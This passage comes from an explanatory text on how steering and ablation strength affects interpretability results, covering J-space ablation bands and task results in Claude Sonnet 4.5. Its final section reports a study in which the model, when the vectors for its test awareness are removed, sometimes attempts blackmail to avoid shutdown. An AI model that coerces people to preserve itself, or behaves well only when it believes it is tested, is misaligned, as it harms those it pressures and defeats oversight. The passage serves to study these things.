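Fractions of the norm are useful for comparing layers and models, because the length of the residual stream changes with depth and differs between architectures. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescales the directions for seven behaviours at a layer to their average length $m$, and reports each intervention as

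$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m}{r}$$

where $r$ is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. With $m = 20$, $r = 100$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the intervention adds 30% of the norm.

But a change that is small compared with the whole activation may be enormous for one feature. In the first example, adding 20% of the norm would move the projection by five times its usual variation. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, who steered models towards and away from harmful uses of software tools, therefore measured the coefficient in units of

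$$\sigma = 1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,\left|u_j - \text{median}_k\,u_k\right|$$

where the $u$ are the projections of a set of reference activations on the direction. For a bell curve, $\sigma$ equals the standard deviation, but outliers barely affect it. If the projections are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15, their distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 12, so $\sigma$ is about 1.5. The ordinary standard deviation would be 5.1, almost entirely because of the 15. In Llama-3.1-8B, $\sigma$ was 3.54, so a coefficient of 4 moved the activation by about 14. The unit does depend on the reference prompts, and a feature that hardly varies on them will have a very small $\sigma$.

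### Weak interventions and false negatives

As noted earlier, a swap changes little when the activation contains little of either concept. If it has an amount $c_s$ of the source concept and $c_t$ of the target, the swap formula from the previous section simplifies to

$$h' - h = \alpha\,(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

Swapping amounts of a concept of 2.25 and 1.25 changes the activation by 1, while swapping amounts of 0.25 and 0.05 changes it by only 0.2. A researcher who sees no effect from the second swap has hardly tested whether the model uses the concept.

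This probably helps explain why, in the 192 swaps described earlier, Gurnee and colleagues succeeded most reliably with countries and had little success with number words. They used four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four items and four types of question in each. They tested each of the 16 types of question on all 12 ordered pairs of items in its category, such as France to China, which gives 192 trials.

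The researchers measured how strongly the model represented each source concept before the swap. They used the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the word and answer positions. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest.

Doubling the coefficient $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, so for some concepts the single swap had been too weak. But a double swap overshoots, so the higher count doesn't show that 2 is the better setting. If the model has amounts of 2 for "France" and 0 for "China", a single swap exchanges them to give 0 and 2, while a double swap gives −2 and 4. The non-negative sums that define the J-space never contain a negative amount. A success required the right capital, language or continent for the new country, so general damage probably doesn't explain the extra 25 successes,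 but they are weaker evidence of how the model normally answers than the first 76.

Partial ablations can also miss an effect. Zhou found 256 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that respond to frightening scenes, and scaled their activity down to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. Complete removal lowered the model's recognition rate for frightening scenes by 12.9 percentage points and left its recognition of other emotions almost unchanged. Most of the loss appeared only near complete removal, so a researcher who stopped at 50% could have concluded that the neurons hardly mattered.

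The outcome measure can also hide a weak effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, point out that steering may make a concept's words more likely but still too rare to appear in sampled text. Suppose steering increases the chance of a completion expressing a concept tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 384 completions, the number they sampled at each strength, the expected count rises from 0.04 to 0.4. Most experiments of that size would find no instances with or without steering.

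### Strong interventions and false positives

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change a model's answers. One reason is that the model rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, so a large added vector shrinks everything else. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation and has 7% of its length, the original content keeps 99.8% of its size after rescaling. If the vector is as long as the activation, the original content keeps 71%, and if it is twice as long, 45%. Later layers then receive a weakened representation of the prompt, along with a direction far stronger than any that occurred in training.

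In Zhou's experiment, a model steered toward fear had to label each scene as happy, sad, frightening or neutral. As the steering coefficient rose from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 2, the share of scenes it called frightening rose from 5.4% to 12.9%, 17.9% and 60.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average share of each emotion that the model labelled correctly, fell from 61.1% without steering to 33.9% at 1 and 36.8% at 2, when guessing would give 25%. The rise in "frightening" labels therefore doesn't show that the intervention worked best at 2. Too many of these labels can't explain the drop in accuracy at 1 either, because the model still called fewer than a fifth of the scenes frightening, so the intervention had already damaged its ability to tell the emotions apart.

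The sadness direction gave worse results. Every positive coefficient Zhou tried made the model call at least 98.6% of the scenes sad, and the model's accuracy was about chance. The direction clearly influences which word the model chooses, but these runs don't show how it normally recognises sadness.

An ablation reaches its maximum strength when the projection is zero, but it can still push a model outside its normal range. Zero may be an unusual value for the feature, and the effects of removing many directions over many layers add up. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing more directions per position, or using later layers, tended to make the model's descriptions of its own experience incoherent. If a model can no longer write coherently, the loss of one particular behaviour is poor evidence that the behaviour depended on the ablated feature.

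### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive how a model's output should change as the steering coefficient grows. Their simplified model turns each context directly into a vector $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get logits. They assume it has learned the word probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average activation on texts that express a concept, such as joy, minus the average on texts that do not.

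In this model, adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of each word $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that affects all words equally. $M(z)$ is the word's average log-probability after texts with the concept minus its average after the other texts. The probability of the word after steering is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

For example, suppose $M$ is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for all words unrelated to joy, and that their probabilities before steering are 1%, 9% and 90%.

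| $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | Unrelated words | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%, but the probability of "happy" rises and then falls. A word gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average $M$ of the model's current output, and that average increases with $\alpha$. The average passes 1 when $\alpha$ is about 2.25, after which "happy" loses probability to "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every word rises and then falls except those with the highest or lowest $M$, and that words in the target concept peak later than other words. The peak also depends on the context, which suggests that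 no single coefficient is best for all prompts.

The theory also predicts the damage to the model as a whole, measured by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Near zero, the increase is approximately

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2$$

where the bar means an average over contexts of how much $M$ varies among the likely next words. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of cross-entropy, where the curve is flat. In the example above, the damage is about $0.059\alpha^2$, while the probability of the joy words initially rises by about $0.099\alpha$. Doubling a small coefficient thus doubles the intended effect and quadruples the damage.

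The quadratic formula does not hold for real models at large coefficients. Their final normalisation removes the length of the residual stream, so as $\alpha$ grows, the logits approach those of the steering vector alone. The output stops depending on the prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off at a high value.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models with 12 concepts. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy in every model rose as the coefficient $\alpha$ moved away from zero in either direction, then flattened at large values. How often the concept appeared, as judged by another language model, mostly followed the S-shape. The exceptions came from ranges of $\alpha$ where the steered models produced strings of punctuation. The proofs rely on strong simplifying assumptions, such as each word belonging to exactly one concept, and they cover adding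 a direction rather than ablating or swapping one.

They propose a two-step rule, based on the theory, for choosing the coefficient. The first step finds the largest value before the output degenerates, meaning that nearly all the probability goes to a few words or the prompt hardly affects the output. The second searches below that value for the coefficient at which the concept appears most often while the damage stays within a budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy. The rule narrows the search, but the researcher still has to choose the budget.

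### Limits on collateral damage

Other recent studies set such budgets in terms of the tasks that the model must still be able to do.

| Study | Limit on damage | Strength chosen within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Balanced accuracy stays at or above 85% of normal, and no more than 80% of answers name the target emotion | A modest one, 0.5 for fear |
| Bonás and colleagues | Accuracy on legitimate tool use falls by at most 5 percentage points, and each of four kinds of faulty output rises by at most 5 | The smallest that does about as well as the best |
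| Raj | Accuracy on each of three general benchmarks falls by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points | The one with the largest effect on the behaviour |

Bonás and colleagues choose the weakest intervention whose effect is within one standard error of the best. If strengths of 1, 2 and 4 reduced harmful calls by 10, 29 and 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, they would choose a strength of 2. This avoids increasing the strength for little extra effect. On 914 test cases not used to choose the strength, accuracy on legitimate tool use changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points.

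Raj applied the limit to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so an intervention passed only if there was evidence that it was safe. After choosing a layer and a coefficient, Raj froze both and tested them on new questions. An intervention survived if it still had a reliable effect on the behaviour and met the limit on all three benchmarks. Only 37.5% survived with a limit of 1 point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. Chance may partly explain why so few survived the strictest limit. The new question sets had 1,172 to 1,500 items, so 1 point is a difference of only 12 to 15 answers.

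These limits protect only what the researchers measure. Raj found that interventions within the limit could still harm abilities outside the three benchmarks. Zhou's coefficient of 0.5 stayed within its limit on emotional scenes. When Zhou applied it to photographs of damaged buildings, the model said "unsafe" more readily and recognised 75.7% of the unsafe buildings, up from 27.0%. But its sensitivity, which measures how well it separates unsafe buildings from the rest regardless of how readily it says "unsafe", fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

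Lowering an intervention's strength does not always make it more specific. Sharma and colleagues removed different shares of the projection onto the two-direction subspace for deceptive requests. The table shows the change in the refusal margin for the target category and the largest change in any other category.

| Share removed | Gemma-2-9B, target | Gemma-2-9B, largest other | Llama-3-8B, target | Llama-3-8B, largest other |
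|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.79 | 2.09 | 1.60 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 2.20 | 2.50 |

Weakening the ablation reduced its side effects, but its intended effect shrank at least as fast. In Gemma, the largest side effect was about equal to the intended effect at full strength and more than twice the intended effect at one-tenth strength. This is probably because the categories share directions, so removing less of a shared direction reduces every effect together. General damage is a poor explanation, because removing random pairs of directions had effects 147 to 319 times smaller on average. The test covers only one subspace at one layer in each model, but it suggests that fixing an ablation's poor specificity requires choosing better directions, not just using a smaller coefficient.

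### Why several strengths tell more than one

A dose-response curve plots the outcome against the strength of the intervention, and it can reveal errors that a test at only one or two strengths would miss. In the steering example, a researcher who tried only a coefficient of 5 would see "happy" become less likely and might conclude that the direction suppresses it. The curve shows that the word's probability more than triples at smaller coefficients before falling. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, a comparison of two points made it look as if a backup had switched on, but the intermediate points lay on a straight line.

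The curve also shows whether half an ablation has about half the effect. Removing half of the projection produced 46% of the full change in the refusal margin in Llama-3-8B, but 23% in Gemma-2-9B. A comparison at half strength alone would make Llama seem more dependent on its subspace than Gemma, even though Gemma shows the larger effect at full strength.

Curves of effect against strength are especially useful for comparing two directions, because one may need a larger coefficient than the other. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it what it noticed. They added directions for 100 concepts throughout the user's message, at a range of strengths. At its most effective strength, the part of a concept's direction inside the J-space led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the J-lens vector did. The part outside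 produced few correct reports, even at strengths several times larger. A test at a single strength could not have ruled out that the outside part only needed a larger coefficient.

Interventions that keep a feature within the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts are the most informative about how a model normally works. If the effect grows steadily with intervention strength within that range, while unrelated tasks and matched-norm controls stay flat, that is good evidence that the model uses the feature. If the effect appears only at strengths where the controls also begin to fail, general damage to the model is at least as likely an explanation.

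A curve also makes it easy to pick the strength with the most impressive result, which may be partly due to luck. Raj's procedure guards against this by fixing the strength before the final test. Even then, the effect may differ in size on new inputs. At a coefficient of 0.5, Zhou's fear direction raised the share of "fear" answers by 7.5 percentage points on the images used to choose the strength, and by 45.7 points on a separate set of the same size.

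## Why one study ablates at light, medium and heavy strength

Most of the experiments in the last section varied a coefficient, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) varies the layers. Its light, medium and heavy ablations all remove ten J-lens directions at each token position, and differ only in the band, the range of layers where the directions are removed. The aim was to find which abilities of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depend on the J-space in general. Swaps can't test this for most tasks because the researcher has to know in advance which concept to exchange, and nobody knows, for example, which concepts a model needs to write a sonnet.

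### The procedure

At every position and every layer in the band, the program finds the ten most active J-lens vectors and sets the activation's projection on each of them to zero before the model continues. The removed concepts therefore change with the position and the layer.

The program makes an exception for the tokens the model is most likely to produce next. It first runs the model without ablation, records the ten likeliest next tokens at each position, and leaves the J-lens vectors for those tokens alone. Suppose that, at the end of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the ten likeliest tokens include "8" but not "spider" or "legs", and the most active J-lens vectors are those for "spider", "legs" and "8". The program removes the vectors for "spider" and "legs" but keeps the one for "8". The researchers wanted to test the reasoning that leads to the answer, and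 if the program also removed "8", a wrong answer might only mean that the model could no longer say the right word.

Ten vectors is fewer than half of the 25 or so that are meaningfully active at a typical position, but many of those 25 overlap in meaning. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest that several vectors may describe facets of one object or scene, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. An experiment in which the model read lists of unrelated words supports this. Only one or two of the words it had read appeared in the J-lens readout at a single layer, and about six appeared across all the workspace layers. Removing ten vectors per layer may therefore remove most of the separate ideas at a position.

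Ablating a wider band of layers removes more for three reasons. First, it removes concepts that later layers write back, as the last section explained. Second, it removes concepts that ranked eleventh or lower at one layer but move into the top ten at the next, once the others are gone. Third, the J-lens vector for a word points in a somewhat different direction at each layer. If the vector for "spider" is (1, 0) at one layer and (0.8, 0.6) at the next, removing the first from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), which still has a projection of 0.6 on the second. Removing that requires another ablation at the next layer.

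Gurnee and colleagues draw the three bands in a figure, but they don't state in the text where each band begins and ends, or how they chose those boundaries. Elsewhere they give layer numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them to fit this scale, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the model, and neighbouring sampled layers are about four points apart.

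### Locating the workspace layers

Varying the band makes sense because the J-space carries abstract content only in the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues used several measurements to find the boundaries of that middle region.

The first compares the J-lens vectors of different layers. At each layer, one can make a table of how similar every pair of vectors is. For example, "spider" may be close to "ant" and far from "Paris". Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then measures how well the tables of two layers agree:

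$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L \rangle}{\lVert \bar K \rVert\,\lVert \bar L \rVert}$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, the bars mean that the row and column averages have been subtracted, and the angle brackets mean to multiply the tables entry by entry and sum the results. The value is 1 if both layers arrange the words in the same pattern, even if their vectors point in quite different directions. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block, and a short one at the end. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the researchers sampled only some of the layers, and in some other models the change is more gradual.

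Four further measurements change at about the same depths.

| Measurement | First third | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How peaked the readout is | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence from one position to the next | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Accuracy at predicting the next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Share of the activation's dimensions that the J-lens vectors fill | Small | Much larger | Rises a little more |

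The researchers used excess kurtosis to measure how peaked a readout is. It is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. For example, if 99 tokens score 0 and one scores 10, the excess kurtosis is about 95. A value near zero in the early layers suggests that the scores there are mostly noise.

Persistence measures how often the readout's top token is still on top some positions later, compared with when the positions are shuffled. An abstract topic such as grief should persist over many words, unlike information about a single word. Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where the model's top choice for the next token is among the top J-lens tokens. Its steep rise marks the point where the J-lens vectors stop representing intermediate steps and start to drive the next word.

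These measurements put the workspace at about layers 38 to 92, which is 14 of the 25 sampled layers. But they all use the J-lens, so the workspace may start earlier in a form that the lens can't detect.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran a test that doesn't use the J-lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They varied the mixture in steps from all one country to all the other, for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line between the activations produced by each country alone. In the early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country's activation until the mixture crossed a threshold, then switched to the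 other's.

This is good evidence that something changes in the model itself at about the depth where the workspace seems to begin. The change is gradual, since the switch became sharper over roughly layers 21 to 42. The evidence doesn't prove that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

The end of the workspace is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they set it partly after the fact and have no principled definition that separates workspace representations from those that drive the next token. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the J-space well before layer 92.

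### Two measures for each band

For each band, the researchers report the ablated model's accuracy on two-step questions, such as the one about the spider. They also report its agreement with the unablated model on ordinary text, which is the share of positions where both models have the same first choice for the next token.

The two-step questions are a positive control. Earlier swaps had shown that the model uses J-lens vectors to answer them, so an ablation that didn't reduce accuracy on these questions would be too weak to test anything else. Without ablation, the model answered nearly all of them correctly. Ablation significantly lowered its accuracy, and heavy ablation brought it close to zero.

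Comparing the ablated model's predictions with the original model's on ordinary text checks for general damage. At most positions, the ablation disturbed the predictions much less than it did on the two-step questions, so the loss of two-step reasoning was not part of a uniform collapse. The test is a little lenient, though, because many tokens in ordinary text follow from grammar or the last few letters, and even a badly damaged model might predict them.

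Gurnee and colleagues show four positions where ablation did change the prediction. At each one, the right word depended on background information: the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, or whether a passage treated an imaging technique as medicine or as physics. The removed J-lens vectors often corresponded to words for that background. The ablated model still predicted a plausible next word, but it was a generic one that did not reflect the context. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such failures are.

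They also ran a control that removed random directions, but they show it only for the medium band. A random direction usually has a very small projection, so removing one changes little, and this control would be easy to pass unless the researchers matched the size of the change. The heavy band has no such control, although it should do the most general damage. The model can still do some tasks under heavy ablation, which partly makes up for the missing control, because a model with widespread damage should fail at those too.

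Removing attention heads instead of projecting out J-lens vectors gives similar results. Gurnee and colleagues identified the heads that best copy J-space content from one position to another, then set the output of the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers to zero. In the layers where this had the most effect, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% with random heads. But when the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it noticed, its rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it. Removing heads, like removing directions, can therefore take away an ability that depends on the J-space while leaving the prediction of ordinary text almost unchanged.

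### The fourteen tasks

The researchers then ran all three ablations on fourteen tasks. They expressed each score relative to that of the unablated Sonnet 4.5, and included the unablated Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison. If the ablated Sonnet scores below Haiku, the ablation has reduced performance more than switching to the smaller model would.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the normal score, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU); finding the odd one out; copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD); judging whether a text is positive or negative; judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
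| Well below the unablated Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet; completing analogies; summarising; answering trivia questions (TriviaQA); two-step questions; translating; writing sonnets |
| Much less affected when the model writes out its reasoning | School arithmetic problems (GSM8K), which the model solved once with written steps and once without |

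Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without much of its J-space, the model can still parse, classify and extract text, but can no longer work out an abstract description of the context and build an answer from it. The two-step questions are repeated here, so they add nothing to the positive control, but the other tasks broaden the evidence.

The results also fit a simpler explanation. In the five tasks the model still passes, the answer is already in the prompt or is one of a few fixed options. In the tasks it fails, it has to produce the answer itself. This could explain why it still passes exam questions but fails trivia questions, although both test knowledge of facts. The ablation also spares the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens at each position, which may contribute to the difference. When the model has to answer "positive" or "negative", both words are probably among those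 ten, so neither vector is removed.

Answer length, another possible explanation, doesn't fit all the results. A summary or a sonnet has many tokens, and a small error at each one can add up. But the analogies and two-step questions have short answers, and the model still failed on them. It also did better on the arithmetic problems when it wrote more.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a comparison that avoids both problems. In their version for language models, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last. Only the number of unrelated words in between varies, so the form and length of the answer stay the same. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but did not impair it when there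 was no gap. If this holds up, it will be better evidence of selective damage than a comparison between tasks such as exam questions and sonnets.

The arithmetic problems come close to such a comparison because both conditions use the same questions. A model that must answer at once has to keep the intermediate results in its activations, whereas one that writes "4 + 17 = 21" can read the 21 from its own text at the next step. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result this way, and it fits the earlier finding that swapping "4" or "17" had almost no effect when those numbers were in the prompt.

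The ablation procedure probably explains some of the protection too. When the model answers directly, 21 is an intermediate result that is unlikely to be among the next ten tokens, so the program can remove it. When the model writes its steps, 21 is the next token at one point, and the program leaves it in place there. This is compatible with the researchers' interpretation, since writing a result down does turn it from an intermediate step into an output. But the size of the difference depends partly on the rule that exempts upcoming tokens, and the protection might be weaker without it.

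It is hard to predict from these results whether another task would survive ablation. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as more "automatic", but say they can't tell in advance which tasks will need the J-space. They even suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't need it, which would make "automatic tasks survive ablation" true by definition rather than a finding.

### What survival and failure show

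Ablating at several strengths is useful because the same result means different things at each one. A heavy ablation removes more of the J-space and also does more general damage, so a task that survives it probably doesn't need what it removed. A light ablation does little general damage, so if a task fails under it, the loss of J-space content is the more likely cause.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a task that needs the J-space fails 50% of the time under light ablation and 95% under heavy ablation. Suppose also that general damage makes a task that doesn't need the J-space fail 4% of the time under light ablation and 30% under heavy ablation.

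| Result | Probability if the task needs the J-space | Probability if it does not | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails under light ablation | 50% | 4% | Needing it, by 12.5 to 1 |
| Fails under heavy ablation | 95% | 30% | Needing it, by 3.2 to 1 |
| Survives light ablation | 50% | 96% | Not needing it, by 1.9 to 1 |
| Survives heavy ablation | 5% | 70% | Not needing it, by 14 to 1 |

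Using only the heavy band would give a researcher strong evidence about the tasks that survive but weak evidence about those that fail, and using only the light band would do the reverse. If a task survives the light band but fails under the heavy one, the result is still ambiguous. The task may depend on layers that only the heavy band covers, the model may have compensated for the light ablation through self-repair, or the heavy ablation may have caused general damage.

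By this reasoning, the results for the five tasks that survived heavy ablation are the firmest of the fourteen. How much they show depends on how completely the ablation removes the concepts, and as noted earlier, a J-lens ablation probably leaves some of each concept behind. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that pushing the activation past zero in the opposite direction could compensate, but that this would also push it along whatever part of the J-lens vector is wrong.

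Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise a related worry in the same collection as Dehaene and Naccache. They distinguish the J-space from the model's real workspace. The real workspace may, for example, have a single direction for "sheepdog", or separate directions for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. If the J-space leaves out much of the workspace, or includes things that don't belong to it, experiments that target the whole J-space will give distorted results. The model could then still perform a task under heavy ablation because the task uses a part of the workspace that the J-lens doesn't capture.

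In the positive control, what heavy ablation leaves behind is not enough for two-step questions, so the model can't simply be using a slightly weaker copy of its workspace. Still, another task might need less of a concept than a two-step question does, or might need concepts that have no single-token name. The safer conclusion is that exam questions and grammar judgements don't need the parts of the J-space that this procedure removes, rather than that they don't need a workspace.

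### When a wider band reaches layers with other functions

The layers added by widening the band may do something different from the original ones, so a task could fail for a new reason. The argument so far is based on treating a wider band as a larger amount of the same intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on naming and avoiding a concept shows that this can happen. The model reads the sentences described earlier, which imply a concept such as "France" without naming it, and has to name either that country or a different one. Psychologists use a similar test on people because deliberately avoiding a word that comes to mind seems to require conscious control, while saying it does not.

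The researchers kept the 63 items on which the unablated model did both tasks well, giving the implied word a probability of at least 85% when asked for it and at most 15% when told to avoid it. They then removed the J-lens vector for that one concept, either early or late in the workspace.

| Layers ablated | Asked to name the concept | Told to avoid the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | Almost no change | About five times as likely to say it by mistake |
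| 75–92 | Less likely to say it | Even less likely to say it than before |

In the late layers, the vector seems to represent an intention to say the word, so removing it makes the word less likely under either instruction. In the early layers, the model seems to use the vector to recognise which word to avoid, but it doesn't need the early vector to name the concept.

Some of the increase in mistakes could have occurred by chance, because the researchers selected items with a low mistake rate. But inhibiting another concept in the same category, the control described earlier, increased mistakes only slightly, so neither chance nor general damage explains the full effect.

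Each band covers five sampled layers, which Dehaene and colleagues give in unscaled numbers as 9–13 and 18–22. The researchers removed the same single concept in both bands. The two ablations were equally strong by any simple count of layers and directions, yet they had opposite effects on the avoidance task, so a band's width can't be the only thing that determines its effect.

Other results suggest that the layers differ in function. When Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 affect the answer at different depths. Changing the 21 had an effect only around layer 71, and changing the 42 only around layer 79. A light band that ended before layer 71 could leave this calculation largely unharmed, while a wider band could destroy it by reaching the layers where the model uses the 21. The task would then look resistant to light ablation even though it depends heavily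 on the J-space.

The objection matters more for tasks that fail than for tasks that survive. If a task survives ablation of a wider band that also disrupts other functions, it doesn't need those functions either. The exception is a task on which two effects cancel out. On the avoidance task, ablating a band that covered both ranges would make the model worse at recognising the forbidden word and also less able to say it. The model might then avoid the word as often as before, but for a different reason. None of the five tasks that survived heavy ablation asks the model to withhold an answer, so this kind of cancellation is unlikely to explain their scores.

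A failure that appears only under heavy ablation is harder to interpret, because the model may have computed the answer but lost the ability to output it. The rule that spares the ten most likely next tokens is meant to prevent this. The naming experiment did not use that rule, because its purpose was to remove the word the model might output. In the fourteen tasks, the program would have spared "France" at the position where the model was about to output "France".

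The rule gives less protection to words the model plans to say later. At the start of the second line of a couplet, Sonnet 4.5 already represents "fight" as its planned rhyme, but the next word is "Prepared". "Fight" is probably not among the ten most likely next tokens, so the program can remove it. Poor sonnets may therefore result from losing planned words as well as abstract reasoning about the poem. This is less of a concern for two-step questions, because swaps have separately shown that the model uses the intermediate concept.

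A more direct test would move a band of constant width through the network. If a task failed with the band at layers 38–54 but not at 75–92, the early content would be the likely cause. Gurnee and colleagues did this for single concepts in the naming experiment, and the same design could cover all ten directions and all fourteen tasks.

### Are three bands arbitrary?

A critic could also say that the three bands are arbitrary. The workspace measurements give no reason to use three strengths instead of two or ten, and the text gives no rule for where each band starts and stops. With slightly different limits, the model might have passed a task that it failed under medium ablation.

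The main conclusions don't depend on exactly which layers the light and medium bands cover. Exam questions count as surviving ablation because the model could still answer them under heavy ablation, and this would be true wherever the researchers had placed the other two bands. Moving those bands by a layer or two could change whether a task survives light ablation but fails under medium, but Gurnee and colleagues don't base their conclusions on such results.

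The two measures reported for each band also make the choice of band less arbitrary, because they describe an ablation's strength by its effect on the model. Heavy ablation, for example, nearly abolishes two-step reasoning. A researcher who ablated different layers but found the same effect on two-step questions and similar agreement on ordinary text would have a comparable ablation.

An ability that survives heavy ablation may still depend on the workspace if the heavy band doesn't cover all of it, and the measurements leave some doubt about where the workspace starts and ends. The model may have verbal content before layer 38 that the J-lens fails to read, and the researchers had no firm criterion for ending the workspace at layer 92.

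Three bands are also too few to show whether a task's score falls gradually or suddenly as more layers are ablated. A gradual fall suggests that the task draws on content throughout the workspace, or that damage is building up, while a sudden drop at one layer would suggest that the task depends on a particular step in the computation. One could distinguish these patterns by starting with a single layer and widening the band by one sampled layer at a time, which would take 14 runs to cover the whole workspace. Running the matched-norm control at each width would show whether general damage grows at the same rate.

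## Necessity tests on test awareness, honesty and reports of experience

The fourteen tasks in the last section are fairly easy to mark. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes ablation tests on three behaviours that are harder to judge: declining to blackmail someone, admitting to a fabrication and describing an experience. Removing J-lens vectors changed all three. How strongly each change supports a claim of necessity depends on what the researchers compared it with.

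### Test awareness and blackmail

The test-awareness experiment used a scenario from earlier safety research that sometimes leads a model to attempt blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email, and it learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. While the model was still reading, its J-lens readouts contained words for leverage and threat, as well as words that mark a situation as artificial. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it had recognised a test.

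Researchers removed the J-lens vectors for the words that mark the scenario as artificial. The model responded 30 times to each of six prompts, with and without the ablation.

| Outcome | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The drop from 71% to 3% is mainly a check that the ablation worked, since removing the J-lens vectors for certain words should make a model say those words less. The finding is the rise in blackmail, and chance is a poor explanation for it. If the ablation made no difference, all 13 attempts would occur in the ablated runs only about once in 10,000 repetitions of the experiment.

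In the other 167 responses, the ablated model still did not attempt blackmail, usually giving an ethical reason such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Test awareness therefore contributed to the good conduct, but the model usually behaved well without it. Test awareness may have been necessary in some individual runs, but nobody can tell which ones, because the model's responses vary at random and no ablated response has an exact unablated counterpart.

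The experiment compares the ablation only with no ablation, so it lacks a matched-norm control. The ablation might disturb the model and make it follow its principles less reliably for reasons unrelated to tests. This is less likely because the ablated model still reasoned coherently and treated the shutdown as real. Removing equally active vectors for unrelated words would have been a better safeguard.

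### Silent recognition or written words

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, suggests instead that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. The text a model writes becomes part of its input, so once it has written that the scenario is a test, that sentence influences everything it writes afterward. Without the sentence, its behavior could change even if its internal assessment of the situation stayed the same.

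This objection has some merit because the ablation covered the whole workspace, including the late layers. In the experiment on naming and avoiding a country, removing a word's vector at those layers made the model less likely to say the word.

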